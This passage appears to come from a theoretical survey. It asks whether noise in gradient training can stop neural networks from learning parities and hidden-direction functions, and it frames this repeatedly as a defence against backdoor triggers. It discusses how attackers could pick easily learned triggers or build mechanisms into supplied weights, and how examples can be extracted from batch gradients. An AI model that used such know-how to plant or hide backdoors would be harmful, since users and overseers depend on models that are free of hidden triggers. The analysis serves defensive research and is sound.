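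Abbe and Sandon also state the result for long inputs in general. Suppose a network of polynomial size trains on n-bit inputs, using full gradients for fewer than 2^(n/10) steps, with a learning rate and gradient range each at most 2^(n/10) and noise of variance at least 2^(−n/10). For all large enough n, its accuracy on parities stays below ½ + 2^(−n/10). At 1,000 bits, these limits allow about 10³⁰ steps and noise with a standard deviation as small as about 10⁻¹⁵.

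Even the parity version is of little use for realistic batches. In the worked example, the batch needs 10²⁶ examples to bring the advantage below 0.01. The junk flow of a real run may be much smaller than 10⁸, since few gradients come near the maximum length. But even if every example's gradient had length at most 1, limiting the junk flow to 10⁴, the batch would still need 10¹⁸ examples.

### Short parities, uneven inputs and ordinary data

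A degree-k monomial is a parity on k bits. If the k bits are chosen at random, CP is about one divided by the number of ways to choose them. That number is polynomial in the input length n if k is constant, but it outgrows every polynomial if k grows with n, however slowly. Gradient descent with full gradients, polynomial resources and noise at least inverse-polynomial in n can therefore learn random degree-k monomials only if k is constant.

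For constant k, learning is possible because the designer can build every candidate parity into the first layer. With 100 bits and k equal to 3, this takes 161,700 units, each computing one three-bit parity as a cosine of the number of ones. Training then only has to find the unit that matches the labels. In *Provable limitations of deep learning*, Abbe and Sandon (2018) conclude that gradient descent can learn only "local" functions in this family.

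These values of CP assume that every bit is equally likely to be +1 or −1, but how well noise hides a parity depends on the data as well as the function. Suppose that a share ρ of the inputs have bits that average μ. On those inputs, a k-bit parity averages μᵏ, so even parities with no bits in common are correlated. *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs* bounds the resulting increase in CP by a constant times ρ² · μ^(4k). If every bit in every input has a 95% chance of being +1, two 10-bit parities with no bits in common have a squared correlation of about 0.015. With balanced bits, CP for parities of 10 bits out of 100 is below 10⁻¹³.

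Families other than parities also have a low CP. Abbe and Sandon describe an arithmetic task in which the network is given a list of numbers and a single digit of their supposed sum, and has to classify that digit as right or wrong without being told which symbol stands for which digit. The proof covers this task but not the version that shows the whole sum, because random sums are hardly ever right, and a training set with enough correct ones would depend on the hidden code. Abbe and Sandon expect that version to be hard as well.

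They don't expect a low CP for ordinary image or sound recognition. The objects in a photograph are correlated with whether it was taken outdoors, which is correlated with whether the top left pixel is sky blue. A network with random weights probably already computes something slightly correlated with that pixel, which gives gradient descent a weak signal to start from. If this is right, the tiny noise that prevents a model from learning a long parity from full gradients would not prevent it from learning ordinary tasks, or any unwanted behaviour that is correlated with simple features of the data.

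### Cross-predictability and statistical dimension

Statistical dimension counts a family's nearly uncorrelated functions even if a random draw almost never picks one of them, while cross-predictability depends on which functions a random draw is likely to pick.

Abbe and Sandon construct a family of functions that is hard by statistical dimension but easy by CP. It contains the 2ⁿ parities and about 2^(n²) functions that equal the first input bit on all but n inputs. The parities give the family a very large statistical dimension, so no efficient SQ learner can learn every member. But a random member is almost certainly one of the functions that nearly match the first bit, so CP is close to 1 and a learner that just outputs the first bit is nearly always right.

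Because CP is an average over pairs of functions, it can also hide the fact that part of a family is hard to learn. In *Average-case statistical query algorithms*, Boix-Adserà combines the parities with an equal number of functions that are −1 everywhere except at one input. Two random members both come from the second group a quarter of the time, and are then almost identical, so CP is about ¼. The theorem therefore gives no limit, even though half of all draws are parities. Boix-Adserà instead computes CP for the hard part alone and corrects for how often a draw falls in it.

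A low CP shows that noise hides a typical function in a family, but an attacker planting a backdoor needn't choose at random and may pick one of the few that are easy to learn.

Boix-Adserà also examined whether the older statistical query proofs give an equally good bound for Gaussian noise, but the bound they give is weaker. Gaussian noise practically hides an adversarial error much smaller than itself, so a learner that tolerates the noise would also tolerate small enough adversarial errors. The older proofs rule out such a learner. But the errors must stay hidden over every query in the run, and each weight at each step counts as a query. For 200-bit parities in the worked example, the better of the two resulting bounds limits the advantage to about 0.28, leaving out a constant factor, compared with 0.00009 from the general theorem. Abbe and Sandon get the smaller figure by treating the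 gradient as one vector with noise on every coordinate.

### One fixed target and random starting weights

The theorem applies to a random target and any starting weights. For parities, it also applies to a fixed target and random starting weights. If the starting weights are drawn independently from one distribution, shuffling the input bits makes no statistical difference, so the network does equally well on every parity with the same number of bits. A network that fails on a random 100-bit parity therefore fails on any particular 100-bit parity.

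Abbe and Sandon conjecture that random starting weights could make the added noise unnecessary. If the target is almost uncorrelated with everything the neurons compute at the start, they expect gradient descent and SGD to fail to learn it in any polynomial number of steps. Abbe and Boix-Adsera (2022), in *On the Non-Universality of Deep Learning*, keep the noise and study training procedures with symmetries of this kind, which many standard architectures have. They characterise which functions a fully connected network can learn slightly better than chance, and find that using more than two layers gives no advantage for this.

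A developer who fine-tunes an existing model starts from trained weights, not random ones. If earlier training left features correlated with the target, the symmetry argument no longer applies.

### When SGD on single examples fails

Since SGD can learn parities from single examples, a proof that it fails needs stronger restrictions. Abbe and Sandon prove three such results.

The first restricts how much each example can change the network and needs no added noise. Every weight has only about log n bits of precision, and the number of weights updated per step must grow more slowly than n/log n, whereas ordinary training updates all of them. Under these limits, SGD can't learn parities on n bits within 2^(n/24) steps. Each example of a 1,000-bit parity gives a linear equation that takes 1,001 bits to write down, and a step that changes too few bits can't store it before the next example replaces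 it. The result holds however large the network's total memory is. For other families with a low CP, the number of steps is CP^(−1/24), and the number of weights updated per step must grow more slowly than |log CP|/log n. The restriction on updates can't be much looser, because SGD can learn parities if it updates a number of weights proportional to n.

The second result uses uniform noise instead of Gaussian noise. Suppose no example moves a weight by more than 1, and the noise is equally likely to take any value between −100 and 100. If the weight ends up 30 higher, every movement between −1 and 1 was equally likely to produce that change, so the change gives no information about the example. Only changes beyond 99 in either direction can give any, and they occur about 1% of the time. Abbe and Sandon set the range of the noise to p times the largest movement, where p is the number of weights,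 so that on average about one weight per step gives any information. This reduces the problem to the earlier case, where few weights are updated.

They concede that the noise looks "ridiculously large". It would still largely cancel out over a long run, and SGD could learn most reasonable functions to some degree with a low enough learning rate, though that rate is lower than anyone is likely to use.

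Abbe and Sandon's third result needs much less noise per step. To hide a parity, the noise only has to make the final weights uninformative, not each update, and Gaussian noise builds up from step to step. They add a larger amount of noise to the starting weights and a smaller amount at each step. The standard deviation of the per-step noise is proportional to γ^(3/2), where γ is the learning rate. The updates are proportional to γ, so at low learning rates they are larger than the noise. If the number of steps grows as 1/γ and the first three derivatives of the loss stay bounded, accuracy on parities falls towards 50% as γ approaches zero.

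However, the bound requires an extremely low learning rate. Ignoring constant factors, the rate must be well below 10⁻¹³ for a network with 10,000 weights, 1,000-bit inputs and derivatives of at most 1, so training would take more than ten trillion steps. SGD can learn parities with a constant learning rate and less noise.

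## Proofs that noisy SGD can still learn hard functions

SGD can learn parities despite small amounts of noise because, with the right network, it can carry out any efficient learning algorithm. Abbe and Sandon proved this for batches of a single example. If some algorithm learns a family of functions on n bits from random examples in polynomial time, then SGD can train some polynomial-size network to nearly the same accuracy in a polynomial number of steps. The gap in accuracy vanishes as n grows. Gaussian elimination is such an algorithm for parities, so the theorem covers them. The network's designer has to know the algorithm but not the target function, so the starting weights contain no information about which bits the parity depends on. No such theorem can hold for population gradients, because a tiny amount of noise on them is enough to hide a parity.

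### Weights as memory, gradient steps as writing

An algorithm needs something to compute with and somewhere to keep its results. The network in the proof has a separate part for each.

The computing part is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates, with one neuron per gate. Each neuron outputs 2 for true and −2 for false. An AND neuron adds its two inputs and subtracts 2, which gives 2 if both are true and −2 or −6 otherwise. The activation function, which turns a neuron's total input into its output, is flat above 1.5 and below −1.5. These totals all lie in the flat regions, where a small change to a weight has no effect on the output. The gradient for the circuit's weights is therefore exactly zero, so training never damages the circuit.

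The memory part stores each bit as the sign of a weight. At each step, the circuit switches a control neuron on or off to determine whether that weight affects the network's output. If it doesn't, its gradient is zero and the bit stays the same. If it does and the output is wrong, the gradient step pushes the weight towards zero. The learning rate is high enough that the weight overshoots to exactly the opposite value, which flips the bit.

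When the network's output is correct, the loss is zero and no weight changes, so the network can't store the example. To get round this, the designer adds a random bit to each input. While collecting data, the network uses this bit as a guess at the label, outputs the opposite of the guess, and sets its control neurons to store the example with the guessed label. If the guess is right, the output is wrong, and the gradient step writes the example into memory. If the guess is wrong, the output is right and nothing changes. Half the examples are lost this way, but the stored ones are a fair sample with correct labels.

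For a 100-bit parity, the memory holds 100 examples of 101 bits each, plus a 7-bit counter. The network stores an example only if its input isn't a sum, modulo 2, of inputs already in memory. After about 200 examples the memory is full. The network then labels any new input by expressing it as a sum of stored inputs and adding their labels.

Abbe and Sandon also describe starting weights that don't depend on the family of functions. A network with these weights runs every program of up to log log n bits in parallel and keeps the one that predicts best on fresh examples. For 1,000-bit inputs, log log n is about 3 bits. No useful program is that short, so the guarantee becomes meaningful only for unimaginably long inputs.

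### How much error the construction tolerates

The circuit is robust to noise because its neurons' inputs stay at least 0.5 away from the edge of the flat regions. The memory is more fragile. A weight that should not affect the output may start to affect it slightly, and every flip makes existing errors worse.

Abbe and Sandon therefore redesigned the memory. The new activation function is also flat around zero, which removes small leaks. The network writes to each memory unit only once. It outputs ½ while collecting data, so both labels produce a gradient. A label of +1 doubles the weights in the unit, and a label of −1 multiplies them by −2. The size of the weights then indicates whether the unit is in use, and their sign indicates the label.

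This network can learn from t examples even if every weight receives an error of up to 1/(n²t) at every step. The proof only needs the errors on each weight to total no more than 1/n² over the run. It doesn't rely on random errors cancelling out, so even an opponent who knows the target and chooses every error within this limit can't prevent learning.

For a 1,000-bit parity and 1,020 examples, the formula limits the noise to about 10⁻⁹ per weight per step. This is a million times the noise that stops gradient descent from learning such parities from population gradients. The network can still learn with this much noise because a single example can double the weights that store it.

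These figures only illustrate the formula, because the proof assumes inputs of more than 10²³ bits. The proof also uses a learning rate of about 2 × 10⁸³, so the gradients in this example would have to be accurate to about 5 × 10⁻⁹³. The version without noise isn't practical either, because it needs at least 10⁷⁹ memory units. Abbe and Sandon estimate that a gentler activation function would reduce this minimum to about 1,000.

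### Extracting one example from batch averages

Abbe and colleagues showed that averaging the gradients of many examples, as large training runs do, preserves the details that this construction needs if the gradients are precise enough.

Suppose a learning algorithm has to count how many of the 1,024 examples in a batch have 1 as their first input bit. The exact average of that bit over the batch is a multiple of 1/1,024. If the computed average is off by less than 1/2,048, rounding it to the nearest multiple of 1/1,024 gives the exact average, and therefore the count.

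A single gradient step can supply such a count. Suppose the labels are 0 and 1 and the network outputs f(x) = 1 − w · q(x), where q(x) is 1 if the input has the property being counted and 0 otherwise. The weight w starts at zero, so the network outputs 1 for every input and only the examples labelled 0 have any loss. With the loss ½(f(x) − y)², the gradient with respect to w is minus the fraction of the batch that has the property and is labelled 0. A step with a learning rate of 1 then sets w to that fraction. The network counts examples labelled 1 in a similar way, on alternate steps.

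To extract an example, the learner treats each one as a string made up of the label and the n input bits. It builds a prefix, which is empty at first, and uses a fresh batch in each round:

1. It counts the examples that begin with the prefix and, for each later position, how many of those have a 1 there.
2. If no example matches the prefix, it tries again with the next batch.
3. If exactly one matches, every count is 0 or 1, and together they spell out the rest of that example.
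4. If several match, it adds one bit to the prefix, choosing 0 or 1 at random in proportion to the counts, and continues with the next batch.

If the prefix reaches full length, the learner returns it as the example. Either way, the result has the same distribution as an ordinary random example. Abbe and colleagues prove that the procedure takes at most 10(n + 1) batches on average. For random bits and batches of 1,024, it takes only about 12 batches, because each added bit halves the number of matches and a ten-bit prefix therefore matches one example on average.

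Extracting the 120 examples that Gaussian elimination needs to learn a 100-bit parity takes roughly 1,450 batches, or 2,900 gradient steps if each step can count only one of the two labels. A learner that sees only population averages, with errors of up to one in a million, would need more than 6 × 10¹⁷ queries. Extraction works with errors almost 500 times as large because it gets its information from sampling noise, which makes the average differ from batch to batch.

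The procedure works only if a single example's contribution to the average, 1/b for a batch of b, is large enough to stand out from the error. Abbe and colleagues suggest that the procedure may also be relevant to privacy, where this kind of extraction is unwelcome.

### Thresholds for batch size and precision

The precision ρ in these theorems is the spacing of a fixed grid. The algorithm clips every gradient value to [−1, 1] and rounds it to a multiple of ρ, so d-bit precision means ρ = 2⁻ᵈ.

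If bρ is below 1/8, SGD can match any learner that works from examples. The limit is 1/8 instead of the 1/2 that extraction alone requires, because the simulation in the proof allows for errors four times the precision. To imitate a learner that uses m examples, SGD needs on the order of mn/δ steps, where δ is the permitted increase in error. The batch size and precision can stay fixed as the problem grows.

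At the other extreme, when b is well above log(n)/ρ² and the number of weights and steps is polynomial in n, the rounding is coarse enough to cover the difference between the batch average and the population average for every weight at every step. An opponent who controls the rounding can then base replies on the population average alone. SGD can therefore do no more than a statistical query learner with a tolerance of ρ/8, and all the limits on such learners apply.

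The table gives both thresholds for a batch of 1,024 and for 7-bit precision. The rough figures use log(n)/ρ² with 1,000-bit inputs. The others use the constants in the proof, with 10⁸ network weights, a million steps and δ = 0.01.

| Fixed quantity | SGD can match any learner that uses examples | SGD can do no more than statistical queries |
|---|---|---|
| Batch of 1,024 | ρ below 1/8,192, so at least 14 bits | Roughly, ρ well above 0.08; with the proof's constants, never |
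| 7-bit precision (ρ = 1/128) | Batches of up to 15 | Roughly, batches well above 113,000; with the proof's constants, at least 80 million |

The entry is "never" because ρ would have to be about 2.2, which is wider than the whole range of gradient values. A batch of 1,024 at 7-bit precision falls between the thresholds, where Abbe and colleagues leave open what SGD can learn.

Training on all m examples of a fixed set at every step follows a similar rule, with m in place of b. At 10-bit precision, a specially built network can extract every example from a training set of 120, and so learn a 100-bit parity. The proofs that noise hides parities from full gradients therefore cover averages over the whole distribution or over enormous batches, but not repeated passes over a small training set. Abbe and colleagues also prove a much weaker negative result for a fixed training set, which applies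 only if the number of examples exceeds roughly the number of weights times the number of steps, divided by ρ².

None of these thresholds carries over directly to real hardware, which mostly uses floating-point numbers, whose precision is relative to the size of the value. The common 16-bit format bfloat16, for example, stores 7 bits after the leading 1, so neighbouring values differ by less than 1%, even near 10⁻²⁰. On a fixed grid with ρ = 1/128, a value that small rounds to zero.

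This probably helps the learner. If one example in a batch of 1,024 matches, the average is 1/1,024, which bfloat16 represents exactly. A network could therefore distinguish one match from none, although the fixed-grid rule guarantees extraction at 7 bits only for batches of up to 15. But floating-point rounding can also destroy information. For example, adding 0.001 to a weight of 1 in bfloat16 leaves the weight at 1. Whether extraction works depends on which quantities the computer rounds and how large they are at the time.

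### Trading width for precision

The networks described so far imitate general algorithms. For sparse parities, a much simpler network can compensate for imprecise gradients with more neurons. In *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (October 2026), Singh, De Llanza and Buckley worked out how many it needs.

The target function is a parity on k of D input bits, each +1 or −1, and the network has one hidden layer. The learner receives the population gradient for each first-layer weight with an adversarial error of up to τ. About k neurons are enough to represent the parity once the k bits are known, but finding the bits can take far more neurons.

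In their construction, each neuron adds up a pool of s input bits. The gradient for the weight on bit d depends on the label multiplied by that bit. If d belongs to the hidden subset, this product is the parity of the other k − 1 bits, because multiplying by the same bit twice cancels it. A neuron whose pool contains those k − 1 bits gets a signal of about s^(−(k−1)/2). Smaller pools therefore give stronger signals, but more of them are needed, about (D/s)^(k−1) · log D, to ensure that some pool contains the right bits. One round of gradients then reveals the whole subset.

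For a three-bit parity among 100 bits, a pool of all the bits gives a signal of about 0.01, so a few neurons are enough if the errors are smaller than that. With errors of around 0.1, each pool can contain only about 10 bits, and the network needs on the order of 100 neurons. If the errors stay the same size as the number of bits, D, grows, the network needs on the order of D² neurons, which is 10,000 for 100 bits. These figures leave out constants and logarithmic factors.

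Singh and colleagues also proved a matching lower limit on effective width, the number of independent functions needed to approximate what all the neurons compute. A thousand copies of one neuron, for example, have an effective width of one. If the first-layer weights start out non-negative, the smallest effective width that reveals the target is proportional to D^(k−1) · τ², up to logarithmic factors. For weights of either sign, the proven minimum is lower by a factor of D, and it isn't clear whether a trainable network could exploit the difference. The limit also assumes that the first layer doesn't change when every reply is zero, whereas in ordinary SGD sampling noise would keep changing it.

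Longer training can make up for lower precision. Averaging over N fresh examples reduces the sampling error to about 1/√N, so the formula suggests that the product of N and the effective width must reach about D^(k−1). A network with ten times the effective width would need a tenth of the examples. This holds only while the first layer stays fixed, because gradients from different stages of training don't measure the same thing.

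The experiments fit the formula, but they were small. Singh and colleagues trained networks on three-bit parities with 5, 7, 9 and 11 input bits and added up the effective width over all the steps needed to reach a given accuracy. The totals divided by D² were roughly the same for each input length. However, D² grows less than fivefold over this range, and the method gives only an upper bound on effective width. In runs with 10 input bits, networks kept fitting the training data faster as effective width increased, but beyond a certain point they took longer to do well on new data.

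Whether a developer can use gradient noise to stop a model from learning a short trigger therefore depends on the size of the network as well as the size of the noise. Noise that stops a narrow network from learning a three-bit parity may not stop a wide one.

### Whether artificial networks matter

Nobody trains networks like the ones in the universality proofs. Abbe and Sandon call their choices unreasonable in many ways and note that running the algorithm directly would be much more efficient. They sketch a version with a lower learning rate, but they don't prove that it works. In that version, memory weights start at an unstable balance point and a slight push sends them to one side. Abbe and colleagues say that their network "doesn't look anything like deep learning in current practice". They also cite a result by Malach and others that just requiring the network's output to start near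 zero can significantly change what gradient training can learn.

This is a good reason not to expect ordinary SGD to learn long parities, and networks with standard random starting weights do fail at them. But one counterexample, even a contrived one, is enough to refute the general claim that a certain small amount of noise stops SGD from learning hard functions, whatever the network. Abbe and Sandon draw the same conclusion, which is why their own negative results restrict the batch size, the noise or the number of weights updated per step. The objection is weaker for short parities, because the network of Singh and colleagues is just a layer of neurons that each add up some of the inputs.

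A developer who draws the starting weights at random knows they contain no hidden mechanism for extracting examples, but one who fine-tunes a downloaded model has to trust whoever supplied it. An attacker could in principle build such a mechanism into the weights, though it would be easier to put the backdoor there directly. An honestly pretrained model is harder to assess. Its weights were not designed to store examples, but they are far from random and already perform a great deal of computation, so neither the universality theorems nor the proofs for random starting weights settle what noisy fine-tuning could teach it.

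## Proofs about the noise ordinary SGD produces

Apart from rounding, the only error in standard SGD is sampling noise, since there is no opponent and no added Gaussian noise. Sampling noise averages to zero at every step, so it doesn't consistently work against the learner. It is also uneven across weights, because the gradient for a first-layer weight is proportional to the input that the weight multiplies. A weight whose input is nearly always zero receives almost no noise, while its neighbour may receive a lot.

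The impossibility proofs so far assume an opponent, added noise from a fixed distribution, or training that updates only a few weights per step, so none of them shows that standard SGD fails at anything. Barzilai and Shamir prove that it fails on some targets. They also collect cases where statistical query (SQ) bounds predict that learning is hard but SGD learns without difficulty.

### Where query bounds are too pessimistic

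Suppose each input is a string of a million random bits, written as +1 and −1, and the label equals the bit at one fixed position. After 40 examples, the chance that any other bit has matched the label every time is about one in a million, so 40 examples are enough to identify the right bit.

A learner can find the right entry by multiplying each input by its label and averaging. If every input is scaled to length 1, the right entry of the average is exactly 0.001, while the others are typically around 0.00016. The errors in the other entries have a combined length of about 0.16, which is 160 times the signal, but the right entry still stands out because those errors are spread over a million entries. An opponent allowed to shift the average by a distance of 0.1 can erase the right entry with a shift of only 0.001. Barzilai and Shamir prove that a learner facing such an opponent needs at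 least τ²d/2 queries, where τ is the tolerance and d is the number of bits. With τ = 0.1 and d = 1,000,000, that is 5,000 queries. SGD on a suitable sparsely connected network needs only on the order of log d steps.

Estimating the average of random matrices shows a similar gap. *On Mean Estimation for General Norms with Statistical Queries* (2019) proves lower bounds which imply that, for d × d matrices that never lengthen a vector, a query learner needs either exponentially many queries or a tolerance that shrinks polynomially with d. The plain average of about log d matrices is already accurate to within any fixed error, and SGD can compute it, whereas the tolerance bound suggests a sample size polynomial in d.

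Tensor PCA is the task of finding a hidden direction in noisy arrays of numbers. In its matrix version, each sample is the same simple matrix, built from an unknown direction v, plus independent Gaussian noise in every entry. A statistical query (SQ) bound that Rishabh Dudeja and Daniel Hsu published in 2021 predicts a sample size of order d² in d dimensions, but gradient methods need only order d. Ignoring constants, that is a million samples versus a thousand when d is 1,000. Training starts near a point where the gradient is close to zero, so an opponent who chooses the noise can cancel the weak signal, whereas sampling noise is not chosen to do so.

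A developer who relied on the query bounds in these cases would greatly overestimate how well noise protects a model.

### Hidden directions and alignment

Barzilai and Shamir study targets that depend on the inputs only through a few hidden directions. A single-index target is a function of one weighted sum of the inputs, z = u·x, where u is the hidden direction. A backdoor that responds to one particular combination of a thousand features would be an example. A multi-index target is a function of p such sums, with p much smaller than the number of inputs d.

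The weights of the network's first layer form a matrix W with one row per neuron. Alignment is the cosine of the smallest angle between the space spanned by these rows and the space spanned by the hidden directions. It is 0 if the two spaces are perpendicular and 1 if they share a direction. For one neuron and one hidden direction, it is the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between them. With d inputs, two random directions typically have an alignment of about 1/√d, which is 0.01 when d is 10,000.

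With one neuron, the gradient on example t is a number aₜ times the input xₜ. The number is the slope of the loss with respect to the neuron's total input. After T steps with learning rate η, the weights are

w(T) = w(0) − η · (a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + a_T x_T)

If the inputs are Gaussian and every aₜ equals the same constant a, the weights follow a random walk. They typically move ηa√T along the hidden direction and just as far along each of the d − 1 perpendicular directions, so the total distance is about ηa√(Td). The ratio of the first distance to the total is 1/√d however long training lasts, so the weights point towards the target no more than a random vector would.

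If the population gradient also has a small component g towards the hidden direction, that component moves the weights by ηgT over T steps. This exceeds the random movement of ηa√T after about (a/g)² steps. Noise a thousand times stronger than the signal therefore delays learning by about a million steps, but doesn't prevent it.

### When the random walk is a good description

In real training, aₜ depends on the current example and all earlier ones. Barzilai and Shamir prove that the weights still behave roughly like a random walk as long as rare, very large gradients don't dominate. They measure how much such gradients dominate with the gradient condition number, κ. For one neuron, κ is roughly the largest possible value of a² divided by its average value. If a is always 1 or −1, κ is 1. If a is 1 on one example in 10,000 and 0 on the rest, κ is 10,000, and a handful of examples determine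 where the weights go.

For a wider network, the definition is

κ = G² / min E[(v·g)²]

Here g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the outputs of W, G is the maximum length of g, and the minimum is over all steps so far and all unit vectors v.

The general theorem makes three assumptions:

- The inputs average zero, rarely take extreme values in any direction, and have nearly constant length. Gaussian inputs and random ±1 bits both qualify.
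- The first-layer weights start as independent random numbers with variance 1/d.
- The length of g never exceeds G.

If training uses one fresh example per step and a sufficiently small learning rate, alignment stays below about √(κmp/d), up to logarithmic factors, for at least 1/ψ² steps. Here m is the number of first-layer neurons, and ψ is the largest population gradient possible at that level of alignment. This number of steps follows the (a/g)² rule with noise of order 1. The result holds for any design of the later layers and any method of training them.

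The theorem has two practical weaknesses. First, its general form requires d to be larger than about κ²m², so a network with 1,000 first-layer neurons would need well over a million inputs. Real networks are seldom that narrow relative to their inputs. Second, nobody has shown that κ stays small for deep networks. Barzilai and Shamir prove this only for two-layer networks with common activation functions, trained on the correlation loss, which is minus the product of the label and the network's output. With this loss each neuron trains independently, so the network can also be much wider than the general theorem allows.

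The theorem doesn't conflict with the universality proofs, in which SGD learns parities on specially built networks. Some gradients in those networks vanish at certain steps, which makes κ infinite.

### Periodic targets

Shamir's earlier proof that gradient methods can't learn rapidly oscillating functions assumed that an adversary chooses the noise in the gradients. Barzilai and Shamir remove this assumption for the target sin(u·x), where x is a standard Gaussian input with d dimensions and u has length √d. When d is 1,000, u·x has a standard deviation of about 32 radians, or five full cycles of the sine.

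The population gradient is then exponentially small in d unless the weights are already well aligned with u. For a two-layer network with a learning rate of at most 1/d, the loss stays exponentially close to its starting value for exp(d^(1/3)) steps, except with probability at most 2m · exp(−d^(1/3)). The result holds even if every neuron computes a sine and so has the same form as the target.

At 1,000 inputs, exp(d^(1/3)) is about 22,000 steps, but at a million inputs it is more than 10⁴³. The theorem also holds with any other exponent below 1/2 in place of 1/3, and as the exponent approaches 1/2, the figure for 1,000 inputs rises towards 5 × 10¹³. These figures illustrate how the bound grows but aren't guarantees for a particular network, because the theorem applies only above some minimum number of inputs, which Barzilai and Shamir don't calculate.

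### The information exponent

Targets that don't oscillate rapidly can also be hard to learn. Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020) introduced a measure of this difficulty, the information exponent k, in *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference*. For Gaussian inputs, k is the lowest degree of a non-constant polynomial in z that correlates with the label.

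The labels z³ and z³ − 3z, where z is a standard Gaussian variable, have different values of k. The average product of z³ and z is the average of z⁴, which is 3, so the first label correlates with z itself and k is 1. The average of z² is 1, so the average product of z³ − 3z and z is 3 − 3 = 0. The second label doesn't correlate with any quadratic in z either, because it changes sign with z and z² doesn't. Its average product with z³ is 6, so k is 3.

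At alignment r, the population gradient is proportional to r^(k−1). A random start has an alignment of about 1/√d. The gradient there is constant in size for z³ but only about 1/d for z³ − 3z. By the (a/g)² rule, the second target takes around d² steps, and in general a target takes around d^(k−1) steps.

Ben Arous and colleagues proved that training that uses each example once needs about d examples if k is 1, d log d if k is 2, and d^(k−1) if k is 3 or more. For d = 3,000 inputs and k = 3, that is 9 million examples. Even with the exact population gradient, which has no sampling noise, their analysis gives about d^(k/2) steps, or 160,000 in this case, because the starting region is so flat. Sampling noise forces the learner to take smaller steps, which accounts for the remaining factor of about 55.

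Their proof keeps the weight vector at a fixed length, and its sharp lower bound for k of 3 or more requires a very small learning rate. Barzilai and Shamir prove the d^(k−1) lower bound for standard SGD with learning rates up to about 1/√d, ignoring logarithmic factors. This version requires bounded labels, which rules out polynomials but allows functions such as z² · exp(−z²), for which k is 4. It also covers labels that depend on several hidden directions. If the label is a product of p bounded functions that each average zero and each depend on a different one of p perpendicular directions, k equals p.

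Nearly all the delay comes from finding the hidden direction. In simulations with 3,000 inputs, Ben Arous and colleagues ran SGD on z³ − 3z for 90 million examples from random starts, and SGD used most of them to find a clear correlation. When they started the weights at an alignment of 0.5, SGD converged within 1.5 million examples. A pretrained model that already represents something close to the hidden direction would have a similar head start.

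### Seeing the same example twice

The d^(k−1) limit assumes that SGD never reuses an example. Dandi, Troiani and colleagues (2024) showed in *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks* that two consecutive steps on the same batch can be enough to avoid this limit.

When a neuron's weights start at zero, the first step on an example with input x and label y adds a multiple of y · x to them. If the next step uses the same example, the neuron's total input is proportional to y times the squared length of x. Its response therefore depends on the label, and the second gradient contains nonlinear functions of y, such as y³. This wouldn't happen with a fresh example, because the new input is almost perpendicular to the old one.

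For the label y = z³ − 3z, the average product of y and z is zero, but the average product of y³ and z is 324. The second step can therefore move the weights towards the hidden direction, although the first step couldn't. Dandi and colleagues call the effect of the first step "hidden progress", meaning that the weights have moved towards the individual training inputs but not yet towards the hidden direction.

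They tested this with 5,000 inputs, 15,000 examples and a single neuron. On z³ − 3z, training on the same batch found the direction in two steps, while training on fresh batches learned nothing. On a symmetric polynomial of degree 4, both methods failed within the few steps tested. If z and −z always have the same label, no function of the label can correlate with z.

*Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit* (Lee, Oko and colleagues, 2024) turned this into a guarantee of low error on new data. With reused batches, a two-layer network can learn any polynomial of z from about d examples, up to logarithmic factors, whatever the polynomial's information exponent. Symmetric polynomials are included but take more steps. *Repetita Iuvant* (2024) independently proves a similar separation between repeated and single-pass training.

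Repetition helps only if the learning rate is high enough. According to *From Information to Generative Exponent* (Tsiolis, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2025), learning z³ − 3z takes about d examples if the first of the two steps uses a rate of about 1/d, but the requirement goes back to d² if that rate is 1/d² or below. Tsiolis and colleagues also beat the single-pass limit without returning to an example later, by updating the second layer first and then using its new value to update the first layer on the same example. This introduces y² into the gradient, which lowers the exponent for z³ − 3z from 3 to 2.

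Using the whole dataset at every step has a more modest advantage on symmetric targets. In *Full-Batch Gradient Descent Outperforms One-Pass SGD*, Kovačević, Ji and colleagues (2026) studied y = z² with the correlation loss and found no gain over a single pass, since both need about d log d examples. A few examples with extremely large labels dominate the full-batch average. Capping the quadratic reduced the full-batch requirement to about d examples, while a single pass with a learning rate of up to about 1/d still needed d log d.

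*Statistical-Computational Trade-offs in Tensor PCA and Related Problems via Communication Complexity* (Dudeja and Hsu, 2022) derives a trade-off between the number of passes over the data, the number of samples and the learner's memory. It implies that gradient descent needs more iterations when the sample is too small, but it doesn't rule out learning in polynomial time. The trade-off comes from the learner's limited memory between examples, so it doesn't depend on noise.

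### Added noise that helps the learner

For some targets, no transformation of the label makes the problem easy. The generative exponent, s, is the lowest information exponent that any transformation of the label can produce. It is at most 2 for polynomials but 4 for z² · exp(−z²). SGD with reused batches needs up to about d^(s−1) examples, so for z² · exp(−z²) the guarantee is no better than for a single pass.

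*Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reduced this to d^(s/2) by adding random noise. At each step, the algorithm makes many randomly perturbed copies of each neuron's weights, computes a gradient for every copy on the same batch, and averages the gradients. The errors from that batch differ between copies and largely cancel, while the signal remains. The algorithm also needs a specially chosen loss and activation function. In experiments on z² · exp(−z²), the number of examples needed grew roughly as d², as predicted.

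The table gives the number of examples needed, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors.

| Label | Information exponent | Single pass | Reused batches | Perturbed copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z³ | 1 | d | d | d |
| z² | 2 | d | d | d |
| z³ − 3z | 3 | d² | d | d |
| z⁴ − 6z² + 3 | 4 | d³ | d | d |
| z² · exp(−z²) | 4 | d³ | d³ | d² |

The method requires a lot of computation, because with 1,000 inputs and s = 4 the proof uses tens of millions of copies of each neuron. The noise also differs from the kind a developer would add as a defence, because it affects only temporary copies and averaging removes most of it. But the proof shows that random noise can strengthen a weak signal as well as hide it.

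### Sampling noise as the only safeguard

A developer who relied on sampling noise alone would need training to end before the signal emerged. With d = 4,096 inputs, d^(k−1) is about 17 million examples for k = 3, 69 billion for k = 4 and 280 trillion for k = 5. A single pass over ten trillion examples would exceed the figures for k = 3 and k = 4. These comparisons are rough because the theorems assume Gaussian or similarly well-behaved inputs.

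Most simple triggers would have a much lower exponent. For example, a backdoor that switches on when z is greater than 3 correlates with z itself, so k is 1 and the required number of examples grows only in proportion to d.

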